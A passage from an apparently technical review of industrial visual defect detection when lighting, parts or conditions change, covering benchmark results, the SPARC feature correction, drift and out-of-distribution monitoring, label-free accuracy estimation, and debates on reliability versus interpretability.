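On MVTec AD 2 the effect of lighting looks smaller. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) retrained INP-Former, a recent detector, and tested it on both MVTec AD and MVTec AD 2. The detector extracts a few typical patterns, called prototypes, from the image under test rather than using a stored memory. It then tries to rebuild the image's features from these prototypes and treats whatever it rebuilds badly as a defect. Its AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD, matching the original paper, but only 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. The table shows its results on all eight products under four kinds of lighting. The localisation score uses a stricter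 limit of 5% wrongly marked pixels, so random marking would score 2.5%.

| Lighting | AUROC | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 68.2% | 32.8% |
| Overexposed | 69.3% | 33.3% |
| Underexposed | 64.2% | 28.1% |
| Altered set-up | 66.5% | 23.5% |

The score under regular lighting alone was 68.2%, so changes in lighting do not explain most of the 36-point gap between the two benchmarks. The differences between rows are uncertain because they come from one training run and each product had only 4 to 12 good images per condition.

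However, the overall AUROC of 63.4% is lower than the figure in any row. Each row compares good and defective parts under the same light, while the overall figure also compares good parts under one light with defective parts under another. The detector must be worse at these mixed comparisons, which a factory relies on if it uses one threshold while its lighting varies during the day.

MVTec AD 2 also has two hidden test sets, one with regular lighting and one that mixes in lighting absent from training. On the stricter localisation score, PatchCore fell from 41.9% on the first set to 35.8% on the second, and INP-Former fell from 34.5% to 28.5%. EfficientAD, a detector built for speed, fell from 40.0% to 25.3%.

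INP-Former's default setting of six prototypes worked well on MVTec AD, but on the harder images of MVTec AD 2, a single prototype gave a higher AUROC (65.8%) and better localisation on both hidden test sets. A factory that copies settings from a published benchmark should therefore test them on its own parts.

### New kinds of part

Changing the product can reduce accuracy more than changing the lamp. For *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, researchers photographed 46 used components from two car transmissions and cut the photographs into 15,588 labelled patches. When they divided the patches at random into training and test sets, every fully trained network had an average F1 above 96%. When they tested the networks on a category of component missing from training, such as synchroniser collars, average F1 fell to between 63% and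 71%.

Both tests used the same camera, lamps and rules for labelling defects. The random split overstated accuracy because it put neighbouring teeth of the same gear into both the training and test sets. A factory that tests its network on randomly chosen photographs from its archive may overstate accuracy in the same way.

The study used real worn parts, which makes it closer to industrial practice than most. But the researchers photographed them on a purpose-built stand, and the changes in AeBAD-S and MVTec AD 2 are deliberate too. None of the three datasets covers months of production on a working line, where lamps age, lenses get dirty and suppliers change, so they show that accuracy can fall sharply but not how often it does.

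### Whether larger pretrained models remove the problem

An encoder trained on more varied photographs might describe a scratch in the same way under any lamp. DINOv2, a family of encoders trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, is a natural candidate. SubspaceAD uses the largest version and AnomalyDINO a small one, while PatchCore normally uses an older convolutional network. Han and colleagues tested all three on MVTec AD 2, AeBAD-S and VisA, a set of 12 products with no deliberate change in conditions:

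| Detector | VisA | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 94.3% | 68.7% | 64.1% |
| AnomalyDINO | 95.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| SubspaceAD | 98.1% | 70.9% | 73.6% |

The large encoder gained only 2.2 points over PatchCore on MVTec AD 2, and the small one gained slightly more. Because these detectors also differ in how they compute their scores, Han and colleagues isolated the encoder's effect by running PatchCore with eight encoders. On MVTec AD 2, ResNet-50, a design from 2015, did best with 68.6%, while DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, got 65.2%. On AeBAD-S, DINOv3 did best with 76.6%.

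Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in other recent detectors. Dinomaly, which also builds on a large pretrained encoder, had an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD but 80.3% on AeBAD-S. A better encoder often raises accuracy, but so far it has not stopped accuracy from falling when conditions change. In the gearbox study, DINOv2 with its settings frozen scored about 63% on unseen components, no better than the ordinary networks.

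Multimodal models, which process both images and text, can detect defects without stored images of good parts by comparing a photograph with a description such as "damaged object". AnomalyCLIP does this with CLIP, after learning suitable descriptions from a different set of products. On AeBAD-S, the version trained on VisA had an AUROC of 77.3% in unchanged conditions and between 76.6% and 82.4% in changed ones. The AUROC fell by at most 0.7 points, perhaps because the model does not rely on stored images from the original conditions.

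This steadiness is of little use if the model can't recognise the defects. On MVTec AD 2, the same version scored 52.5%, close to guessing. On vials it scored 27.9%, so it usually ranked good vials as more suspicious than defective ones. CLIP dates from 2021, and current general-purpose multimodal models are far more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how one of them would perform. A factory could test one with little effort on its stored photographs of good and defective parts.

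### How SPARC corrects a detector

Instead of looking for an encoder that ignores lighting, engineers can correct the feature vectors after the change. SPARC, the method that Han and colleagues developed, does this with two to eight good parts from the new lot. It assumes that the feature vector at each position in the image is a sum:

vector = normal appearance + effect of conditions + small remainder

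It further assumes that the effect of conditions varies from image to image, but only along a few directions, which may differ between positions. An edge, for example, may respond to light differently from a flat surface. The correction works as follows:

1. Photograph up to eight parts from the new lot that someone has verified as good.
2. For each position, compute the average of their feature vectors, μ.
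3. Find the directions in which the individual vectors differ from μ. Because the differences add up to zero, eight parts give at most seven directions. These form the columns of a matrix V.
4. Remove those directions from every new vector f:

corrected f = f − V Vᵀ(f − μ)

5. Correct the stored vectors in the same way and rebuild the memory.

Suppose a vector has only three numbers, and two good parts give (4, 1, 0) and (6, 1, 0) at some position. The average is (5, 1, 0), and the parts differ only in the first number, so SPARC sets the first number to 5 in every image. A good part with a strong reflection, (9, 1, 0), becomes (5, 1, 0) and no longer looks unusual. A scratched part, (5, 1, 3), remains 3 away from the average.

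But a burn that also produces (9, 1, 0) becomes (5, 1, 0) too, and the detector passes the part. The correction can't distinguish a burn from a reflection if both move the vector in the same direction. Han and colleagues measured the share of a defective patch's squared deviation from μ that lies in the removed directions. If deviations pointed in random directions, the seven removed directions, out of 1,536, would contain under 0.5% of it. The actual share was 11.9% on MVTec AD 2 and 19.5% on VisA. Some of this is the effect of lighting on the defective patch, which SPARC is meant to remove, but some may be the defect itself.

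Conversely, SPARC leaves in place a change that affects every part equally. If a new lamp shifts all eight good parts by the same amount, the shift becomes part of their average, μ, and creates no differences between them. SPARC therefore suits lighting that varies from part to part, as it does in MVTec AD 2's test images, better than a single permanent change. Subtracting μ as well is not a general remedy, since subtracting it alone raised PatchCore's AUROC by 4 points across all the benchmarks but lowered AnomalyDINO's by 21.

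### How much SPARC helps

The table gives AUROC before and after correction with eight good parts. In the last column, the test excludes every object that appears in the eight calibration images.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD-S | MVTec AD 2, new objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7% → 83.6% | 64.1% → 66.3% | 68.3% → 68.9% |
| AnomalyDINO | 71.7% → 82.0% | 71.7% → 73.5% | 71.5% → 72.2% |
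| SubspaceAD | 70.9% → 85.8% | 73.6% → 88.1% | 71.9% → 77.3% |

PatchCore's gain of 15 points on MVTec AD 2 almost disappears in the last column, where it is smaller than the variation between random choices of calibration parts. This is probably because MVTec AD 2 contains several photographs of the same object under different lights. If one of them is among the eight used for calibration, SPARC removes whatever is specific to that object, and the others then look more normal than they should. The last column is the better guide for a factory because a production line photographs a new part each time, although Han and colleagues argue that the main test matches calibrating on an incoming lot.

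SubspaceAD still gains 5 points there. On AeBAD-S, SPARC raised its AUROC under new lighting from 53.2% to 89.7%, close to its 91.3% in unchanged conditions. This is the method's strongest result, although Han and colleagues did not test new objects on AeBAD-S.

A factory could also discard the old memory and build a detector from images of the new good parts alone. FastRef, which does this, used the same eight images. It scored 83.7% on MVTec AD 2 and 68.0% on AeBAD-S, slightly better than PatchCore with SPARC on both. On VisA, where conditions had not changed, it was 10 points worse because the old training images were still useful. SPARC is therefore more attractive for SubspaceAD than for PatchCore.

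### What SPARC requires of the factory

SPARC needs no retraining and no defective parts, but the eight good parts must come from the new conditions. The gains disappeared when Han and colleagues took them from the original training images instead. The parts must also sit in the same position under the camera, because the method treats each position separately. The factory must have kept the feature vectors of its original training images, and it has to rebuild the memory for each new lot.

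Someone also has to check the eight parts for defects. On MVTec AD 2, replacing one of them with a defective part reduced PatchCore's gain from the correction from 14.8 points to 11.7. Replacing three reduced it to 2.6, and replacing four made PatchCore perform worse than it did without the correction. At one defect per thousand, eight unchecked parts would include a defective one less than 1% of the time. The risk is much higher when the factory most needs its detector, such as when a new lot starts with a badly adjusted machine.

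The corrected detector also needs a new threshold, and eight good parts are too few to set one. Even if eight fresh good parts all passed, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31% under the zero-failure rule. The parts used for the correction don't count as fresh. The factory can soon collect a few hundred more good parts, but finding enough defective ones to measure recall under the new lamp takes much longer.

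### Corrections without parts from the new lot

Other methods prepare for changes in advance. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) trained a detector to produce similar features for a photograph and for artificially altered copies of it. During inspection, their method also adjusts the features of each new image towards those of a good training image. On shifted data, they reported gains of more than 10% in AUROC over earlier methods. FiCo, a later detector that builds on this idea, reached only 75.7% on AeBAD-S.

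NFAD makes similar changes to the brightness, contrast, colour or background of good training images, but uses them to find the directions in which the feature vectors move most. It then removes the top 32 of these directions, out of 768. This raised AUROC on AeBAD-S from 86.7% to 91.0% without using any images from the new conditions. NFAD scored lowest on images from a new camera angle, a change that its alterations had not imitated.

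Cao and colleagues also found that defects and changes in conditions do not occupy separate directions. On AeBAD-S, the removed directions contained 42% of the anomaly signal in defective patches and 42% in good ones, ten times the share expected by chance. Removing them still helps because it shrinks both signals by about the same proportion, so the contrast between good and defective patches remains. It also removes more from good patches when the background or lighting has changed.

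A correction can also remove evidence of real defects. Muhamath's method separates each image's differences from the memory into a broad pattern shared by many patches and differences concentrated in a few. It scores only the concentrated differences, because it assumes that a lamp affects the whole image and a defect only a small area. On AeBAD-S this raised AUROC from 67.8% to 72.9%. But AUROC fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for breakdown, one of the four defect types, and from 98.9% to 91.3% on four MVTec AD products in unchanged conditions. Muhamath concludes that real defects can also produce broad patterns. A factory should therefore measure recall for each type of defect under both the old and new lamps before installing such a correction.

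## Whether a change in conditions can be noticed in time

Engineers can correct a detector for new lighting only if they know the lighting has changed. They will know if a technician has just replaced the lamp, but an ageing lamp, a loose camera mount or a supplier's new alloy may go unnoticed for weeks. Software can monitor for such changes, but its alarms can mean several things.

### Unusual parts, changed images and lost accuracy

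An engineer may want to know whether a single image is unusual, whether the images as a whole have changed, or whether the network has become less accurate. These don't always go together:

| Event | Single images unusual | Images as a whole changed | Accuracy lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part arrives with a sticker on it | Yes | No | No |
| A blue conveyor belt replaces a grey one, and the network ignores the belt | Yes | Yes | No |
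| The lamp dims by 2% | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| A worn tool makes cracks that look like harmless tool marks | No | Hardly | Yes |
| The customer tightens the limit on voids | No | No | Yes |

A monitor for unusual images would raise an alarm for every part on the blue belt, although the network still works. It would probably miss the new cracks, which are much more serious. When the limit on voids changes, the photographs stay the same, so a monitor that checks only photographs cannot detect the change.

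### How detectors judge a single image

An out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how unlike the training data it seems. Most detectors use one of three kinds of score.

**Confidence.** The detector flags images on which the network has low softmax confidence. Variants use the largest logit or the entropy of the probabilities.

**Feature distance.** The detector measures how far the network's features for the new image lie from those of its training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

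distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the new image's feature vector, μ is the average vector of the class, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose two unrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the average by 2 in only the first feature scores 2² ÷ 4 = 1, while the same difference in only the second scores 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16, because that feature rarely varies so much.

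**Density.** A generative model learns how probable different images are in the training data, and the detector flags improbable ones.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that none of these scores measures whether an image comes from a different source. Their argument against the first two starts from training, which rewards a classifier for features that separate the known classes, not for features that would set unknown objects apart. An unknown object can therefore have familiar features. Low confidence means that the network can't decide between the known labels, which can also happen with a familiar image.

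One test used a small network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which it had not been trained to recognise, overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

A better distance measure would not fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the features of networks trained on ImageNet. The classifier could not fully separate the two in the harder tests, even though it was trained on unfamiliar examples, which a real detector would not have. Using only the most informative directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection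 worse on others, so engineers can't choose them in advance.

Confidence was sometimes low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Networks often have low confidence on photographs of several objects, even though these come from the same collection as the training images. Confidence-based scores distinguished such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which the networks had never seen. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

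A density model that describes familiar parts more accurately can be worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, because it contains no information about where the unfamiliar parts lie. Suppose the brightness of familiar parts follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that of unfamiliar parts follows one with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation. A model that fits the familiar parts perfectly flags both very dark and very bright parts, and its AUROC is 85.5%. A model that wrongly assigns the highest density to extremely dark parts flags only the brightest, and its AUROC is 92.1%.

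Li and colleagues also tried the usual remedies. Combining confidence with distance gave no consistent improvement. Epistemic uncertainty became less useful as the training set grew, because more familiar examples reduce uncertainty about a network's parameters without adding information about unfamiliar objects. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection on most test sets, but its accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions fell by more than 10%. Adding an extra class for "anything else" worked only when its examples resembled the unfamiliar objects that appeared later. When the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers, a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines identified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.

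### When unfamiliar images can be detected

Theory supports part of this criticism. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that out-of-distribution detection can be impossible to learn even under fairly strict assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which assumptions make it possible. Detection can remain impossible to learn even if familiar and unfamiliar images never coincide, because the unfamiliar ones could lie in any gap between the training examples, and in general no amount of training data removes this problem.

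Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar image lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector then accepts a new image if it lies within τ of some training image, and flags it otherwise. This never accepts an unfamiliar image, and with enough training data it rarely flags a familiar one. PatchCore applies a similar rule to image patches. Assuming such a gap is reasonable for a wrong component or a camera with its lens cap on. It is doubtful for a hairline crack, because a photograph of a cracked part may be closer to a photograph of a good part than photographs of two good parts are to each other.

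Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks happen to have such helpful properties. Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of only 32.6% to a benchmark that wrongly included a training class among the unfamiliar images. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC to 91.1%. The paper presents this result as compatible with Li and colleagues' argument.

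A more practical objection for a factory is that these detectors flag too many images that the network handles well. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks to ignore harmless changes, such as a shift in an object's position. When a network does this well, its monitor has little to detect, which is what a factory wants when it installs a new conveyor belt.

A network can Classify most unfamiliar images correctly, so detecting a change in conditions is different from detecting errors. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another, where its accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Six single-image detectors distinguished the two collections with AUROCs of 71% to 77%. Even a perfect detector, which would flag every image from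 the second collection, would have flagged more than five correct outputs for every wrong one.

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) describes a method for finding inputs that a network is likely to get wrong. The method starts with a condition on the output and works backwards through the weights of each layer to derive conditions on the inputs. It flags a prediction as untrustworthy if the input violates too many of these conditions. On more accurate networks, it had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.52 for an earlier method. The tests used tabular data, such as eight medical measurements per patient, so the method may suit sensor readings better than photographs.

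### How many images a batch test needs

A lamp that dims by 2% makes no single photograph look unusual, but it shifts the average of many. If brightness varies between parts with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n photographs varies with a standard deviation of only σ ÷ √n. A common rule in quality control raises an alarm when a batch average is more than three of these smaller standard deviations from normal. For a 90% chance of detecting a shift of δ × σ, the batch must contain about

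n = (4.28 ÷ δ)²

photographs. The table applies this to a line that makes 10,000 parts a day around the clock:

| Shift in brightness | Batch size | Time to fill a batch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 19 | 3 minutes | 1.4 a day |
| 0.5σ | 74 | 11 minutes | One in 3 days |
| 0.2σ | 459 | 66 minutes | One in 17 days |
| 0.1σ | 1,834 | 4.4 hours | One in 10 weeks |

Monitoring in small batches reveals large changes quickly but raises more false alarms. Detecting small changes requires large batches, which take longer to fill. A factory can use both sizes at once. If a change begins in the middle of a batch, the alarm may come one batch later. Even so, at one defect per thousand, the line makes only about two defective parts while it fills the largest batch, so this kind of monitor is fast enough for most purposes.

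The calculation assumes that parts vary independently. If all the parts from one steel coil are slightly brighter than average, batch averages vary more than calculated and false alarms become more common.

Detecting a fall in accuracy takes longer because someone has to establish which outputs were wrong. In one experiment in *What Changed?* (2026), a monitor detected a change in the relationship between inputs and labels after 1,300 samples when the labels arrived at once, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. Late labels did not affect the detection of changes in the inputs. If a plant learns about misses only from customer complaints, the delay could be months.

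### False alarms and missed changes in practice

Monitors usually compare whole distributions and many features, not just one average. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the shares of old and new photographs below each level of brightness. The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in industry, sorts values into bins and compares the share of old values in each bin, e, with the share of new ones, a:

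PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Singh (2026) ran these and other tests on daily batches of census records for 30 days in which nothing had changed, as reported in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares all features together. The last column is for a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones.

| Records per day | PSI | KS | MMD | Classifier |
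|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With 50 records per day, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm every day. With ten bins, each bin holds only five records on average, and chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18 for a single feature. The standard alarm threshold is 0.2, and the monitor checked many features, so at least one was likely to exceed the threshold by chance each day.

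A test can also have few false alarms because it detects very little. When Singh raised the ages in the records by 20 years, the KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days, the classifier on up to 46%, and MMD on almost none.

Some of these figures are puzzling. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on average, more than KS or MMD did. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold for testing many features at once, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables give the same counts with and without it. These discrepancies are not large enough to explain PSI's failure on small batches.

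Almansour and Tonguz tested batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. Detection generally improved with batch size, but the Cramér–von Mises test detected the change consistently with only 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed more. The example line takes just over two minutes to produce 16 photographs and nine minutes to produce 64. Almansour and Tonguz scored the tests only on batches that had changed, so a test that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) settled on batches of 50, because smaller ones were too noisy and larger ones brought no significant gain. Neither batch size transfers directly to a factory, but a factory can measure the false-alarm rate on its own archived photographs from a stable period.

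Which data a monitor compares matters as much as batch size. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) shows that the amount of change a monitor finds depends on where engineers divide the data. Suppose a lamp loses 10% of its brightness evenly over 100 days. Its average brightness differs by 5% between the first 50 days and the last 50, but by only 0.1% between one day and the next. A factory can catch this slow decline by always comparing new images with those from the period when it tested the network.

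Gower-Winter and colleagues also criticise the common practice of judging a drift detector by whether retraining after its alarms improves accuracy. Frequent retraining can improve accuracy even when the alarms are wrong. On one stream of electricity data, adding a drift detector raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.4%, but a program that repeated the previous label scored 84.8%. They conclude that a yes-or-no alarm gives engineers very little information about whether a change matters.

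### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the network's outputs on new images. The simplest estimate is the network's average confidence, which equals its accuracy if it is calibrated. But engineers check calibration on a particular mix of images, and it may not hold for another. Suppose a network is 90% confident in its classification of every casting, and classifies 98% of matt castings and 82% of shiny ones correctly. On an equal mix of the two, it is right 90% of the time, so it is calibrated. If the factory then makes only shiny castings, the network's average confidence stays at 90% but its accuracy falls to 82%.

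A model's confidence can become less reliable under conditions absent from the calibration data. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested models on increasingly distorted images and found that calibration worsened along with accuracy. Temperature scaling had worked well on undistorted images, but it was much less effective than ensembles on distorted ones.

**Average thresholded confidence.** Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't need calibrated values:

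1. Measure the network's error rate on labelled images from the old conditions.
2. Find the confidence threshold t below which exactly that share of these images falls.
3. Estimate the error rate in the new conditions as the share of new images with a confidence below t.

For example, the plain VGG16 was wrong on 26 of the 1,004 KolektorSDD2 test images, or 2.6%. An engineer would set t so that 26 of these images fell below it. If 8% of photographs taken under a new lamp fell below t, the estimated error rate would be 8%. In tests by Garg and colleagues, estimates made this way were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

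**Agreement between models.** Several networks trained for the same task tend to disagree more when conditions make them less accurate. A simple estimate of the new accuracy is the old accuracy multiplied by the ratio of new agreement to old agreement. If two networks agreed on 96% of old images but only 84% of new ones, an old accuracy of 97% gives an estimate of 97% × 84 ÷ 96, or about 85%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that uses disagreement to raise an alarm only when a change reduces accuracy, provided the change meets certain assumptions. In inspection, disagreement would not reveal a new defect that all the networks pass as good.

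*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the two ideas. It merges the predictions of two models to estimate whether each output is right, then applies a threshold like t.

The best evidence on how well such methods work comes from *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten of them with 1,444 trained models on 29 data sets. The methods mostly worked well on artificial distortions, such as added noise, which earlier studies had used most. They generally failed on natural changes, such as new camera locations and backgrounds. A factory that tests a method by adding noise to its photographs may therefore overestimate how well the method will work when conditions change naturally.

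Changes in how often each class occurs are a further difficulty. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked image encoders for blood cells without using labels from the new conditions. With equal numbers of each cell type, true performance had a correlation of 0.89 with a score based on prediction entropy, 0.88 with an agreement score, and only 0.27 with accuracy in the old conditions. When the mix of cell types changed, the entropy score consistently failed, and the study did not test the agreement score under that change. A rise in a factory's defect rate changes the mix of classes in the same way.

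### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every kind of change. Accuracy can be estimated only if the old labelled images and the new unlabelled ones together determine how probable each label now is for each image, which they don't do without further assumptions.

Suppose a network rejects every part with a dark mark. Out of 1,000 parts, 100 used to have a mark, of which 50 were burnt and 50 merely oily. The photographs of oil and burns look alike, and all unmarked parts were good, so the error rate was 5%. Now 200 parts in 1,000 have a mark. There are several possible reasons:

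| What changed | Wrongly rejected parts per 1,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Marks became more common, and half are still burns | 100 | 10% |
| Burnt parts became more common, and good parts are oily as often as before | 44 | 4.4% |
| A leak added 100 oily parts | 150 | 15% |

The photographs are the same in all three cases, so a method that is right about one must be wrong about the others. An engineer can tell which case it is by finding the leak, or an inspector can by wiping a few of the marked parts.

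When defects are rare, missing them barely changes accuracy, so none of these estimates is precise enough to reveal a fall in recall. A factory can instead keep a set of parts with known defects and run them through the line every day. This measures recall under the current lamp and camera within minutes, but only for the types of defect in the set.

Engineers who regularly get labels can also test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats monitoring as a statistical test of whether the average loss in use has risen too far above its normal level. The test limits the probability of a false alarm, so a harmless change such as a blue belt should rarely trigger it.

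### Watching explanations instead of images

Monitoring what the network uses is another way to ignore the blue belt. If the belt never affects the output, a faithful explanation gives it no importance, whatever its colour.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, developed this idea for data in tables, with Shapley values as the explanations. A Shapley value is the average change in a prediction when a feature joins the others, over every order in which the features could join. The values for all features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The monitor works as follows:

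1. Compute Shapley values for held-out records from the old conditions and for new records.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the old explanations from the new ones.
3. Test it on other explanations. An AUROC near 50% means that the model uses its inputs as before. A higher one means that something has changed, and the classifier's weights show which features are responsible.

The researchers built artificial cases to compare tests on a model's explanations with simpler tests. In one, they changed a feature unrelated to the target. A test on the inputs raised an alarm, but tests on the explanations and the predictions did not. In another, the target was the product of two features, and they raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. KS tests on each feature separately did not detect the change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the same tests on the explanations gave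 p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

The explanation monitor has a smaller advantage over better drift tests. According to Mougan and colleagues, a classifier trained on all the inputs together detects the changed correlation, and one trained on the model's predictions handles both cases correctly. The explanation monitor was more sensitive than the prediction monitor and could also identify the features responsible. That could save an engineer time, for example by pointing to one faulty sensor out of fifty.

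A change in explanations can be harmless, however. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that adds two features, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the ranges swap, the explanations change, but the model is as accurate as before. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy or detect a change in the correct labels, and that its value for images is an open question.

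### Explaining a loss of accuracy

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, did test images. Their method, from Siemens and several German universities, estimates how much a change has harmed a network and which parts of the image are responsible:

1. Match each new image with a similar labelled image from the old conditions. Optimal transport chooses the matches so that the total distance between paired images is as small as possible.
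2. Assume that the new image has the same label as its match, and calculate the network's loss.
3. Replace regions of the new image with the same regions of its match and measure how the loss changes. Shapley values then divide the loss among the regions.

If dirt on the lens has made the network reject good parts, restoring the dirty region should reduce the loss. The estimated loss is guaranteed to be wrong by at most 2ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the matching correctly reverses the change and the change altered the label probabilities by at most ε.

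Decker and colleagues simulated eight camera faults on four sets of small images. They restored groups of pixels and measured how well each method's importance values correlated with the actual change in loss. The table gives the results for spatter, which resembles dirt on a lens. The second method compares ordinary explanations before and after the change, and the third keeps only the importance of pixels that failed a KS test.

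| Images | Decker and colleagues | Change in explanation | Explanation and KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Clothing | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Organ scans | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On three of the four image sets, changes in the ordinary explanation had almost no relation to the loss of accuracy. Commercial platforms such as Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI nevertheless offer feature-importance monitoring to warn of such losses. Decker and colleagues object that nobody knows when such a warning is reliable, partly because the explanation methods can react to small changes in the image.

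The paper's own method locates the harm much better, but this doesn't always lead to a repair. Removing the 5% of pixels it ranked highest and retraining the network left 37% of the performance loss on the digits and 96% on the chest X-rays. The experiments don't test whether the method would raise an alarm sooner than a batch test.

The matching step is a serious problem for defect inspection. In the experiments, matched images had the same label more than 85% of the time, but that is far too imprecise to measure a miss rate when one part in a thousand is defective. A faint scratch changes very few pixels, so the closest old photograph to a scratched part will often show a good part. The method would then label the scratched part "good" and count the network's miss as correct.

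## Whether tests of predictions can be enough without looking inside the model

A factory can measure how often its network is wrong without knowing what rule the network follows. Philosophers of science disagree about whether a good test record is enough reason to rely on the network. The question is older than computers, because people have often used things that worked before they knew why. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it works.

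### The case for relying on a good record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend such reliance for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. If people had to check every step, nobody could ever be justified in believing a simulation's results. Durán and Formanek propose "computational reliabilism" instead. On this view, a person may believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

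- checks of the program, and comparisons of its results with reality
- tests of whether the results survive changes to the assumptions
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Testing a model's predictions doesn't require anyone to follow its computation. Factories already rely on human inspectors without being able to trace how their brains recognise a crack. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* makes a similar observation about people in general. It adds that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. People want interpretability when the test score leaves out something they care about, such as performance in new conditions.

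But reliabilists don't consider a high test score sufficient. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people in about 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUROC was 95.4%. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network must have found a real difference between the two groups of photographs. Durán argues that this doesn't justify believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. The network may have used a shortcut, such as a difference in how the photographs were taken.

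For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not yet occurred. Evidence for it has to include sound methods and expert judgement as well as accuracy.

### The case for looking inside

Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, takes the opposite position, that statistics alone can't establish reliability and that interpretability is a precondition for assessing it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

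1. Infinitely many models fit any set of data, and they disagree about new cases.
2. Data alone therefore can't determine what will happen next. Every estimate of a model's error also needs assumptions.
3. Nobody can test those assumptions in all future circumstances. Newton's laws passed tests for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail.
4. An assessment of reliability is therefore only as plausible as its assumptions, and the complexity of deep networks makes theirs hard to assess.

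The first three steps are convincing, but they apply to simple models too. The fourth is weaker when conditions are steady. For example, the zero-failure rule works for any network, however complicated, because its assumptions are about the parts, and engineers can judge those assumptions from their knowledge of the production line.

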